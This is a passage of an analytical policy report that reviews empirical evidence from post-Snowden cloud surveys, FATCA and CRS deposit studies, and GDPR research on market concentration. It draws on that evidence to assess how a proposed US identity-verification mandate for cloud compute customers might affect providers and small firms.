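Amazon's accounts were even less informative. It didn't report cloud revenue separately at the time, so observers looked at the international part of its "other revenue" line, which grew only about 2%. Capacity Media noted that the slow growth might be a Snowden effect, but also that Amazon had cut cloud prices by 28 to 51% that spring. If those cuts had applied to everything in that line, customers abroad would have been buying 40% to 110% more than a year earlier. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* relayed a think tank's claim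 that Amazon's cloud business had reported an immediate drop in sales, which is hard to check without separate cloud figures.

### Forrester's second estimate

Forrester later asked customers what they had done. It surveyed more than 3,000 businesses in June and July 2014, a year after the disclosures. SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015) gives the numbers for the 1,668 respondents outside the United States. About 26% said their company had stopped or reduced spending on American internet services over security concerns. Of those, 34% named fear of spying by intelligence agencies as a reason:

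**26% × 34% ≈ 9% of foreign firms**

The headline overstates this result, since a company that had cut its spending slightly would also have answered yes. According to Henderson, some of the others who cut back wanted to support domestic businesses or had to follow rules against storing data abroad.

Forrester estimated from the survey that American cloud and outsourcing companies would lose $47 billion over three years. That is more than Castro's highest figure, but nearly all of it would fall on traditional outsourcers. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) reported that the loss for cloud services was just over $500 million from 2014 to 2016. Castro's range for the same three years is roughly 40 to 70 times as large.

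Forrester's revision is the better estimate because it starts from reported cuts in spending instead of reactions to the news. But it still relies on customers' self-reports, and part of the period it covers was in the future. The two forecasters may also have defined "cloud" differently.

### Evidence from websites, universities and share prices

Researchers have also measured which companies host foreign websites, which doesn't rely on opinion surveys. In *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation*, Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues (2021) traced up to 200 million internet domains to their hosting companies each year from 2017 to 2021. They classified each host by its home country, so a website in Amazon's Frankfurt data center would count as American-hosted. American hosts' share rose slowly in most of the country domains studied, including an increase from 12% to 22% in Sweden's.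 Local hosts still led in most of the European domains.

American companies hosted only 11% of Russia's .ru domains. Russia had a law on local data storage, but Zembruzki and colleagues could only speculate about whether it had kept American hosts out. Their data do not include Germany's or France's national domains, and counting domains gives a one-page website as much weight as a large online shop.

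*Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021) covers universities in several countries, including Germany, from January 2015 to June 2021. It records whether any internet address under a university's name led to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The number of German universities with such an address rose from 2 to 41, out of 81. The share rose from 14% to 34% in France and from zero to 41% in Austria. Universities in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands used these clouds much more from the start.

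A university counts here even if it uses an American cloud for only one minor service, and many German universities were counted only in the last months of the study, because they used Microsoft products. Fiebig and colleagues attributed the gap between countries to differences in university culture and administration. Distrust after 2013 might have contributed, but both studies begin too late to show whether American providers lost business immediately after the disclosures. Their findings do make it very unlikely that there was a lasting, general boycott.

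In *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (2015), Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues examined 27 cases in which newspapers linked a listed company to NSA spying. They used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared that with how the shares moved around the news. By the day of the report, the shares had fallen about 0.5% more than expected. A day later the average shortfall was 0.4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

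Investors evidently didn't expect a disaster. But the 27 cases fall on only 12 dates, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent tests. The sample also leaves out Amazon and includes firms such as Brazil's Petrobras, which the NSA had reportedly spied on. The researchers suggested comparing affected companies with unaffected competitors, which would have come closer to testing whether customers switched providers.

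### Why more customers did not leave

Many customers turned to encryption, which was cheaper than moving to another provider. In Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, more than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had increased the use of encryption. If a company encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the US government can't read them by going to the company's American provider alone. Encryption would not help a customer who objects to a compute mandate, because the provider would still need to know the customer's name, owners and payment method.

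American companies also opened data centers abroad. Amazon began holding data in Germany for European business customers, and Salesforce and Apple built centers outside the United States. This satisfied customers who wanted or were legally required to keep their data nearby, but an American company might still have to hand over data it held in Germany.

Leaving American providers also offered less protection than customers may have assumed. Castro pointed out that German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order, and American firms led every part of the cloud market, so a customer who left might get worse service and still face surveillance.

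Legal and political pressure probably mattered less. Technology companies asked the US government to release more details about its data collection, and Congress passed a reform in 2015. The reform dealt with the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so it gave a German company little reason to feel safer.

### What customers said and what they spent

The estimates shrink as the questions move from attitudes to money:

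| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Foreign respondents less likely to use an American provider, mid-2013 | 56% |
| Foreign respondents whose company had canceled a project, mid-2013 | 10% |
| Foreign firms that cut or stopped spending for fear of spying, mid-2014 | 9% |
| Forrester's estimate of lost cloud sales, as a share of the foreign sales Castro had expected for 2014–2016 | 0.2% |

The rows come from different samples, and the last one divides one forecaster's estimate of lost sales by another's estimate of market size. Still, the drop from 9% to 0.2% implies that if the firms that cut back were typical customers, they reduced their cloud spending by less than 3% on average. Alternatively, they may have been smaller than most customers, or they may have cut outsourcing contracts rather than cloud spending.

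Surveys can overstate lost sales because respondents who say they are less likely to buy American don't have to follow through. The person answering may be a security specialist who doesn't control the budget, and the company may discover only later what it would cost to move. Surveys can also understate losses, since a customer who quietly picks a European provider for a new project has no American contract to cancel. Castro recognized that American firms had to win new customers as well as keep old ones, and losses of potential customers could build up for years without anyone reporting them.

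A survey about identity checks would have the same problems. If foreign customers say they would leave an American cloud that asked for their passports, their answers show that they dislike the idea but are weak evidence of how many would leave. Researchers would learn more by asking companies, including those that have never used an American provider, which provider they chose for their last few projects and why, and by repeating the questions after the checks begin.

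## Tax reporting on foreign account holders

Banking data offer firmer evidence than surveys on whether customers leave to avoid reporting. Since the 2010s, two sets of tax rules have required banks around the world to identify certain foreign customers and report them to governments. Central banks were already collecting figures on where each country's residents kept their deposits, so economists could track where deposits moved instead of asking depositors what they planned to do.

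### How FATCA and the CRS work

The older rule is the US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It requires banks and other financial firms outside the United States to find their American customers and report them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If a firm refuses, payers in the United States must withhold part of the money they owe it as tax. The first reports arrived in 2015, and almost all foreign financial firms have agreed to take part, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026).

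The second rule is the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), published in 2014 by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. If a Danish resident has an account in Zurich, the Swiss bank reports the owner's name, balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the Swiss tax authority, which forwards them to Denmark every year. The first banks began collecting the information in January 2016, and governments began exchanging it in 2017. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*).

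For new accounts, the bank asks customers to certify where they pay tax. For older accounts, it searches its own records, more thoroughly if the balance is high. If a company mainly holds investments, the bank must also find out who controls it. This check is not required for companies with an active business.

These steps resemble the identity and ownership checks in the 2024 Commerce proposal, but laws against money laundering already required banks to collect much of this information. Studies of the two tax rules are therefore much better evidence of how customers react to reporting than of how they would react to a new identity check at sign-up.

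### Deposits that moved from one haven to another

Before reporting became automatic, governments tried a weaker method, which was to request information about individual taxpayers. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against tax havens (places with low taxes and strict bank secrecy) unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Under such a treaty, France, for example, could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer only if it already had a documented suspicion. The United States made just 894 such requests under all its treaties from 2006 to 2010.

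Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether depositors moved anyway. They used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects banking statistics from central banks, on deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. The figures showed how much French residents held in Switzerland, how much Germans held in Luxembourg, and so on for more than a thousand pairs of countries. For each pair they compared deposits before and after a treaty with deposits in pairs that had no treaty:

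**effect of a treaty = change in covered deposits − change in uncovered deposits**

A treaty reduced deposits in the haven that signed it by about 11%. Companies own some of these deposits and had no reason to react, so if tax evaders owned half the money, their deposits fell by about 22%. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, didn't respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the havens that signed them is unlikely to explain the drop.

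Most of the money apparently went to other havens. Total deposits in the 18 havens that report to the BIS stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits rose 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in each haven with which it still had no treaty. Rich countries signed about six on average, which implies a rise of roughly 7%.

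This is the kind of customer diversion that critics of compute mandates have in mind, but the evidence for where the money went is weaker than the evidence that it left. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that changed from year to year in each haven and each home country, they still found that treaties reduced deposits but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

Diversion also makes a simple comparison of covered and uncovered banks overstate the loss. Suppose each group holds $100 million, and $5 million moves from covered to uncovered banks. The covered banks have lost 5% of their deposits, but the gap between the groups is now $10 million, so the comparison would put the loss at about 10%. A study that compared American clouds with the foreign rivals gaining their customers would exaggerate the loss in the same way.

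### Where deposits went after the CRS

The CRS left depositors with far fewer places to go, because most of the well-known havens joined. In their working paper *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (2018, revised March 2020), Casi, Spengel and Stage studied deposits belonging to residents of 41 EU and OECD countries between late 2014 and late 2017. They compared six havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Hong Kong, with ordinary banking countries. After a haven passed its CRS law, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to the ordinary countries, or about $46 billion across the six. The estimate in the journal version (2020) was 11.5%.

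The effect was much larger for depositors from outside the EU, at 27.9%. For a decade, a European directive had already made many foreign banks either report EU residents' interest income or tax it at the source, so the CRS changed less for those residents.

The United States was the only major financial center that did not join the CRS. Casi and colleagues found that deposits there rose by 10.9% relative to other ordinary countries after the first banks began collecting CRS information. The increase, about $60 billion, was more than the six havens lost, so at least some of it must have come from elsewhere. They found no comparable rise in Britain or the four other financial centers they tested.

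The American figure is much less certain than the one for havens. Its margin of error runs from about zero to 22%, or up to roughly $120 billion. It also depends on one country, so other events there at the time could explain it. The Federal Reserve, for instance, raised interest rates in December 2015 for the first time in almost a decade, two weeks before the first CRS countries began collecting information. Casi and colleagues ruled out a matching change in economic output, but higher interest rates could attract deposits without one. Diversion probably explains part of the increase, but how much is very hard to estimate.

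Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023), in *Automatic for the (tax) people*, used more detailed BIS figures for 2014 to 2019 that separate households from companies. When a haven committed to automatic exchange, household deposits there fell by 28.5%, while company deposits did not respond. They also found that households moved some money to havens that had not joined.

These deposit figures can't show how much money simply went home, but Danish tax records can. Boas and colleagues compared two kinds of transfer from havens to people in Denmark: money from the recipient's own account, and payments from someone else, such as wages or fees. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. They separated in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and transfers from people's own accounts eventually rose by 150% relative to the others. Nearly all of the increase came from the richest 1%. Combining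 this with bank reports and a random audit, they estimated what became of the wealth that Danes would otherwise have kept hidden abroad:

| Outcome | Share of the wealth |
|---|---|
| Owners moved it to Denmark | about 40% |
| Owners left it abroad and began declaring it | about 20% |
| Owners still don't declare it, but the tax authority can now see it | about 10% |
| It remains hidden | about 30% |

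Foreign banks therefore lost a large part of this business, mostly to Danish banks, which already reported their customers to the Danish tax authority. These customers had used foreign banks for their secrecy. Once it was gone, they had little reason to stay, and they weren't looking for a bank outside the rule.

Parrinello reports that the world's total offshore wealth did not fall after the CRS. This is compatible with the Danish result, because Danes own little of that wealth, and new deposits and rising share prices can replace money that leaves. The Danish response may also have been unusually strong. Parrinello cites research that found up to 73% more money returning home from havens that enforced the CRS strictly, and no response in havens that enforced it weakly.

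### What Americans did after FATCA

FATCA gave Americans few places to move their money, since nearly every foreign bank agreed to report. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for the law's effect on "round-tripping", in which Americans hide money in a haven and then use it to buy American shares as if they were foreigners. They could not observe the hiding, so they compared share purchases from havens with those from other countries.

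After FATCA, investment in American shares from tax havens fell by an average of between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion. Worldwide investment from financial accounts in havens fell by between $56.6 billion and $78.0 billion. Both estimates assume that genuine foreign investors had no reason to react to an American tax law. That seems reasonable for the first estimate, but other countries' campaigns against tax evasion could more easily have affected the second, because it covers investment all over the world.

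Some Americans seem to have changed what they owned instead of switching banks. De Simone and colleagues found more investment in homes and art, which banks don't have to report under FATCA. The CRS had a similar gap. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British real estate, according to Parrinello. A cloud customer's only comparable substitute for a rented server may be buying the hardware.

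### Refused customers and the cost to banks

Americans living abroad have often complained that foreign banks closed their accounts or refused to open new ones because of FATCA. That would be de-risking, and a bank with only a few American customers would have an obvious motive for it. Firms that refuse to serve whole countries because of sanctions follow the same logic.

The complaints make it likely that some banks did this, but they don't reliably show how many. Neither does the high rate of participation in FATCA, since a bank can agree to report its American customers and then avoid having any. De Simone and colleagues found that more Americans gave up their citizenship after FATCA. Some may have done so to get or keep a bank account, but others may have wanted to escape taxes or the paperwork of declaring foreign assets. Better evidence would be the share of Americans abroad whose applications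 banks rejected before and after the law, compared with the share for other foreigners in the same countries.

Some banks were also overcautious in that they reported more than they had to. Boas and colleagues noticed that Denmark received CRS reports on publicly listed companies, which the standard exempts. Sending an unnecessary report is presumably cheaper for a bank than working out whether the law requires it. A cloud provider that was unsure whether a customer's AI model met the reporting threshold might likewise report it, which would give the customer less privacy than the law intended.

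Estimates of banks' costs are rough. An August 2018 draft by Casi and colleagues cites estimates that the CRS would cost each affected institution about $100 million for computer systems and up to $800 million in start-up costs. Those amounts could be right only for the largest international banks. If a thousand institutions had spent $100 million each, the total would be $100 billion, and the CRS covers many small fund managers and trust companies that could never have paid so much. The draft puts the British tax authority's cost at about $2 million.

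Banks could also pass the reporting to other firms. Parrinello describes leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man, where the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of CRS countries. Funds, trust companies and wealth managers that held accounts there for their clients had to report it instead. Some of these firms belonged to the clients they were supposed to report.

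Cloud resellers could create the same weakness in compute reporting, because a customer could conceal its identity by buying through a reseller it controls. The Commerce Department's plan to hold American providers responsible for their foreign resellers would make this harder.

### From an American law to an international standard

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) is the best evidence that one country's reporting duty can lead others to write their own. In February 2012, the United States and five European governments agreed in a joint statement to exchange information automatically under FATCA. In 2013, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain, which had all signed FATCA agreements, announced they would exchange the same kind of information among themselves, as Bénétrix and colleagues recount. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange that year and asked the OECD to design a common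 system. The OECD modeled the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) on FATCA, and by November 2019, 107 countries had signed the agreement to carry it out.

The later worldwide standard grew out of FATCA, because the governments involved started from the American law and copied its design. But governments had wanted such a system before FATCA. The European directive on savings income introduced automatic exchange of information among many EU countries in 2005, and the OECD had been pressing tax havens to share information since the late 1990s. FATCA probably made a worldwide standard arrive sooner and cover more.

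Other governments were also copying FATCA so they could tax their own residents' hidden wealth. The American law had shown that even Swiss banks would hand over customer records under enough pressure. Once a bank had built a system to find its American customers, extending it to French and German ones was presumably much cheaper than building a new one.

A compute mandate would have less of this momentum. The 2024 proposal would make American cloud providers collect records on foreigners, so most foreign providers would have no new system for their own governments to reuse. Those governments would gain no tax revenue from copying the mandate, though they might still do so to catch hackers or to learn who is training large AI models. Commerce also has no equivalent of the withholding tax that pushed the world's banks to comply with FATCA.

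The United States gives far less information than it receives. Foreign banks send the IRS the balances and income of Americans' accounts and identify the owners behind holding companies. In return, the United States gives its partners some information on interest and dividends, but not on account balances or the owners of such companies. Casi and colleagues wrote that it sends this information only on request, but Boas and colleagues worked with FATCA reports that the Danish tax authority had received alongside its CRS data, so at least some partners seem to get it routinely.

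*A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) urged other countries to press the United States to join the CRS, which it still has not done. American banks may have benefited if even part of the $60 billion rise in foreign deposits was real. The United States, which began the movement toward automatic reporting, thus became a possible refuge from it. A compute mandate could produce a similar refuge if most countries with large data centers adopted it but one large supplier of computing power declined.

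### Where the parallel with cloud customers fails

Tax evaders have an unusually strong reason to avoid being reported. More than 90% of offshore wealth was undeclared before the reforms, according to Parrinello, so a single report could cost an owner years of unpaid tax plus penalties. Even Danes who came forward under a 2012–2013 amnesty faced penalties of up to 60% of the tax they had evaded. By contrast, a retailer that rents servers in Virginia would owe nothing extra if the Commerce Department learned its name.

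Company deposits are therefore a better guide than household deposits to how most cloud customers would respond. Bénétrix and colleagues found no effect of automatic exchange on company deposits, which suggests that customers with nothing to hide don't leave because a bank reports them. But the CRS doesn't require banks to name the owners of an active business, whereas the 2024 proposal would require providers to identify the owners of every corporate customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected this requirement to drive away the most business, and the deposit figures leave that prediction largely untested.

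Foreigners' deposits in ordinary banking countries provide another clue, because most of those countries' banks took on the same reporting duty. Casi and colleagues found that these deposits, excluding the United States, rose by about 5% after the CRS took effect. The margin of error runs from a 6% fall to a 16% rise, and the comparison has no control group, so a small loss remains possible, but not one as large as the loss among non-EU depositors in havens.

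Money is also much easier to move than software, since a depositor can send a balance to another country in a day or two. Yet a large majority of haven deposits stayed where they were after the CRS. If cloud customers had the same motive as depositors, a smaller share of them would leave in the short run.

In one respect, though, a cloud customer might have more to fear than a bank customer. The CRS sends information to the bank customer's own government, which can demand tax but rarely wants to put the customer out of business. The 2024 proposal would give a foreign government access to the cloud customer's records and the power to cut the customer off. A Chinese AI company could find that far more threatening than a Danish taxpayer with a Swiss account finds CRS reporting.

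Hackers and companies trying to evade US restrictions are the customers most like tax evaders, and they would probably leave first. Their departure would reduce providers' sales, but driving them away is one of the rule's purposes. An estimate of lost business that counted them alongside ordinary customers would overstate the harm to competitiveness.

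## Data protection law and market concentration in Europe

The tax studies followed depositors, so they provide little evidence on whether reporting duties favor large firms over small ones. Economists have studied that question closely for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data about people in the EU since May 25, 2018. The GDPR provides much weaker evidence on whether customers move abroad to avoid regulation, because a French retailer, for example, still has to comply if it moves its data to an American cloud.

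### The duties that matter here

A company must record what personal data it processes and why, keep the data secure, and generally answer within a month when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. After a data breach, it usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Some organizations must also appoint a data protection officer. A company that passes data to a supplier for processing must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and bind it by contract.

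The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, so a small firm could in theory owe more than it earns in a year. Most fines are far smaller. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,730 public fines up to May 2023, a quarter of them under €2,000. Two fines, on Meta and Amazon, made up almost €2 billion of the total of more than €3 billion.

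*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the GDPR as an extension of a 1995 directive. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effect of stricter duties and larger fines on firms already subject to some privacy rules. Many small cloud hosts would start an identity program from nothing, so their set-up costs could be higher.

Other countries have followed the EU's example, and by early 2022, 157 countries had privacy laws. But that count is a poor measure of the GDPR's influence because it includes EU members, which already had such laws under the 1995 directive.

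### Fewer website vendors and a larger share for Google

Most commercial websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and load content. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. The study found that the sites were more likely to keep the top vendors, which raised the vendor market's HHI (a measure of concentration equal to the sum of squared market shares) by 17%.

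The index rose from about 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 69 equally sized vendors to 58. Both index values are very low, partly because the index combines vendors that sell different services and don't compete with each other. Google and Facebook account for the increase. Without them, the index fell by about 6%.

These are relative shares, so Google could have gained share while losing websites. For example, if sites cut their total vendor connections from 100 to 85, and their connections to Google from 20 to 19, Google's share would rise from 20% to 22%.

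The GDPR very likely caused the rise in concentration. Concentration rose by 24% among vendors that probably use personal data and by only 5% among the others, and few other events could have produced that pattern within a week. According to the German research institute ZEW's summary of an earlier version of the paper, websites facing larger potential penalties also dropped more vendors.

Johnson and colleagues reported that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. The changes lasted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely.

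Demirer and colleagues report that Peukert and colleagues also found that concentration rose in online advertising. This gives the result some independent support, but from the same part of the economy.

### Start-ups and apps

Market shares cover only existing firms, so they miss rivals that never entered the market. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies that address this gap. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR reduced venture investment in technology start-ups in the short run. Janßen and colleagues found that it encouraged developers to withdraw existing mobile apps and discouraged them from making new ones.

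Both results fit the prediction that compliance costs deter small entrants, but neither directly measures market concentration. A count of apps gives a rarely used app as much weight as a leading messaging service, so many apps could disappear without much change in what people use. Comparing European start-ups with American ones can also exaggerate the loss, because money that moves from Europe to America counts as both a European loss and an American gain. The same double counting occurred with deposits in tax havens.

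Zhuo and colleagues studied something closer to cloud infrastructure, the connections between the networks that make up the internet. They detected no short-term effect of the GDPR on how often networks in GDPR countries and elsewhere formed or ended these connections. Network operators exchange traffic whether or not it contains personal data, so they may have had little reason to react.

### How European firms changed their use of the cloud

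The data most relevant to a compute mandate come from Demirer and colleagues, who had customer records from one of the world's largest cloud providers. They don't name the provider, and one of the four researchers works at Microsoft Research. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored every month and how much computing it used, measured in core-hours. An eight-core machine running for five hours uses 40 core-hours.

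The sample contains 37,304 firms, almost half of them European. To separate firms under the GDPR from those outside it, the researchers compared customers that had used only European data centers with customers that had used only American ones. They matched firms by industry and previous cloud use, then subtracted the change among the American firms from the change among the European ones:

| | First year | Second year |
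|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing used | −7.8% | −15.4% |

These figures are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. In ordinary percentages, the second-year declines are about 23% and 14%. European firms may have just added data more slowly than American firms did, rather than deleting any. The two groups had followed similar paths before the law took effect, so European firms probably weren't already falling behind for another reason.

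The decline appeared in every industry group. Manufacturers reduced storage the most, by 40% in the second year, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers cut more, even though they sell fewer digital services, because data may be less essential to their production and so easier to do without.

The provider probably lost sales that no rival gained, since European customers do not appear to have just moved their data to another cloud or back to their own machines. The results were similar for firms that seemed to use only this provider, and for start-ups, which rarely own servers. European firms were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud altogether. Some customers might similarly rent less computing under a compute mandate, which would not be customer diversion.

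The researchers also used a market-research database to check which clouds firms used. After 2018, the share of firms using the provider whose records they had rose moderately in Europe relative to the United States, while the share using other leading clouds fell. This could mean that the GDPR helped one large provider, but the database is unreliable. Checked against the provider's own records, it was right about only 65% of the provider's customers and 63% of non-customers. The comparison also covers only large clouds, so it doesn't show whether small hosts lost business.

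### From less storage to higher costs

Demirer and colleagues converted these changes into a cost by treating the GDPR as a surcharge on data. Before the law, a firm paid the cloud provider's price for storing a gigabyte. Afterward, it also bore the expense of securing the gigabyte, answering requests about it, and risking a fine if it leaked. The researchers couldn't observe the surcharge, so they inferred it from how firms behaved.

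The researchers first measured how firms respond to ordinary price changes. When storage becomes more expensive relative to computing, firms store less data for each hour of computing. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. An elasticity of 0.4 means that a 10% rise in the relative price of storage increases computing per gigabyte by about 4%. To avoid confusing price changes with changes in a firm's own needs, they used the list prices at the data centers where each firm had kept its data ten months earlier. Before the GDPR, the elasticity was 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for other services and 0.32 for manufacturers.

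They then looked for shifts after May 2018 that prices and industry trends didn't explain, and calculated the surcharge that would have caused them:

**1 + surcharge = (new computing per gigabyte ÷ old computing per gigabyte)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

If computing per gigabyte rises by 9% and the elasticity is 0.44, the implied surcharge is 22%. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would be only 11%. The result also depends on European and American firms in the same industry having followed the same trend in computing technology. If European firms had taken up computing-heavy work faster for reasons unrelated to the regulation, the estimated cost of the GDPR would wrongly include the effect of that difference.

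On average, the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22.4%. The effect on firms' total production costs was much smaller:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of storing and processing it | Storage and processing as a share of all costs | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Other services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

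Data makes up only 23% of firms' combined spending on storage and computing, and both are a small part of most firms' budgets. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two, with small differences from rounding and substitution.

Applying the percentages to all European firms in these industries gives a total of €18.1 billion a year. This total is rough because it extends results from steady customers of one cloud provider to firms that may never have used cloud services. It also leaves out fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary.

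### Costs for small and large firms

The surcharge was about twice as high for the smallest firms as for the largest. Demirer and colleagues divided the European firms in each industry into fifths by number of employees:

| Firm size | Rise in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

This difference is in v, the variable part of compliance cost per unit sold (F/q + v), so small firms seem to have been at a disadvantage even before counting fixed costs.

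But the difference in variable costs was probably too small to put many firms out of business. If production costs rise in proportion to the surcharge, they would rise by about 0.8% for a software company in the smallest fifth and about 0.4% for one in the largest fifth, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points.

Fixed costs would widen the gap, but the available estimates are poor. Surveys put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest companies. The lower figure is too high for a typical small firm. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, and if each had paid $1.7 million, the total would be over $34 trillion, which is more than the EU produces in a year.

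*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats these studies as robust evidence that the costs fell on small firms and that the resulting concentration benefited large ones. The evidence that small firms bore the costs is good, but the evidence that large firms benefited from concentration is weaker, because the best-measured rise in concentration had mostly disappeared after seven months.

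### How compliance can favor large firms

The most familiar mechanism is fixed costs, such as mapping data, writing privacy notices and training staff. Scale can also reduce the cost of each task. In a 2020 survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, 1% of companies had fully automated their handling of customers' data requests, while 64% handled them entirely by hand. Automation saves money only for firms that receive many requests, which may help explain why small firms paid a higher surcharge.

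A customer-identity duty would have the same effect, unless small hosts could buy automated checks at close to a hyperscaler's cost.

Concentration can also rise because customers prefer large vendors. In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues suggested that larger vendors have more resources for compliance and may also have better products. A website that cuts its vendors from ten to eight will presumably drop the two least useful, even if both comply perfectly. It also has a legal reason to keep well-known vendors, because it must be able to justify its choices.

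This mechanism would be much weaker under a duty to verify customers' identities. A company that rents servers wouldn't be fined because its host failed to check another customer's identity, and the rule would give it no reason to use fewer cloud providers. Some customers might still trust Microsoft with their ownership records more than they would a small host, but nobody has measured how many.

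Legal liability can also pass between companies through contracts. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) gives the example of a company that builds a service on Google's cloud storage. If the storage system violates the GDPR, the company isn't compliant either. Customers therefore want guarantees, and a large supplier can more easily afford the audits and lawyers needed to provide them.

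The 2024 Commerce proposal would make providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks, so providers would put pressure on those resellers. An American provider might decide that supervising two hundred small resellers was not worth the risk and keep only the ten largest. Apart from fixed costs, this is the mechanism most likely to matter for compute, and it would harm small firms abroad as well as in the United States.

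Large platforms can also gain from their position or conduct. *The European Union general data protection regulation* argues that companies that deal directly with consumers have an advantage over outside advertising firms. Google and Facebook can ask their own users for permission, while a little-known advertising vendor depends on websites to ask for it. A dominant platform might also cite the law to justify withholding data from competitors. The vendor study can't separate such conduct from websites' own preferences, although the ZEW summary attributes the rise in concentration to websites' choices of vendor rather than changes in users' behavior.

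A hyperscaler has a similar but weaker advantage, because it already knows its large corporate customers through years of contracts and invoices. It could also impose stricter identity terms on resellers than the law requires, then offer to serve their customers directly. An identity duty would give it an excuse for the stricter terms, and regulators would need evidence about its contracts to tell whether it was trying to win those customers or just being cautious.

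### Short-lived effects and uncounted benefits

The rebound in the number of vendors that websites use is the best argument against treating the GDPR as a lasting cause of concentration. Website operators may have dropped vendors in May 2018 for fear of fines, then added them back when few fines followed. Or small vendors may have taken a few months to update their contracts and win customers back. In either case, the early figures would be a poor guide to the long run.

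Enforcement could determine whether the effect lasts. The effect persisted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most closely, and AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* suggested that publishers' early caution might indicate how they would respond to future enforcement. Demirer and colleagues found that firms in countries with stricter regulators reduced storage by a further six percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A compute mandate that Commerce rarely enforced might likewise alarm firms briefly but have little lasting effect.

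The gap in cloud storage between European and American firms kept growing for two years. It began to level off only in late 2020 and early 2021, when the pandemic and a new California privacy law made the comparison less reliable. So the costs appear to have lasted, even though most of the rise in vendor concentration did not.

Much of the evidence on concentration comes from advertising and website tools, which rely on tracking people. The GDPR made these products themselves harder to sell. Checking customers' identities wouldn't make a rented server less useful, so the same rise in concentration is unlikely in cloud computing unless compliance costs alone can cause it.

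Most of these studies also measure costs without weighing them against better privacy. Lawmakers wanted websites to share visitors' data with fewer companies, and Demirer and colleagues did not try to value that benefit. They do cite evidence that some businesses gained. Aridor and colleagues found that the average value of data to advertisers rose after the GDPR, and Godinho de Matos and Adjerid found that a telecommunications company could target its offers better. These benefits affect whether the law was worth its cost, but they don't refute a finding that small firms paid more.

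Estimates of harm can also reflect changes in measurement. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites research by Goldberg and colleagues that found a 12% fall in page views and online sales in data from the software company Adobe. Part of that fall may have come from visitors who refused tracking but kept shopping, because the data would no longer have included their activity.

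### Lighter record-keeping for smaller firms

The GDPR exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, involves sensitive categories of data, or is more than occasional. Running a monthly payroll is more than occasional processing, so many small firms probably had to keep records anyway.

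In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this and other relief to a new category of "small mid-cap" companies in its Omnibus IV package. The Commission suggested limits of 750 employees and €150 million in annual revenue, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). Parliament and the member states raised these to fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in revenue or €172 million in total assets.

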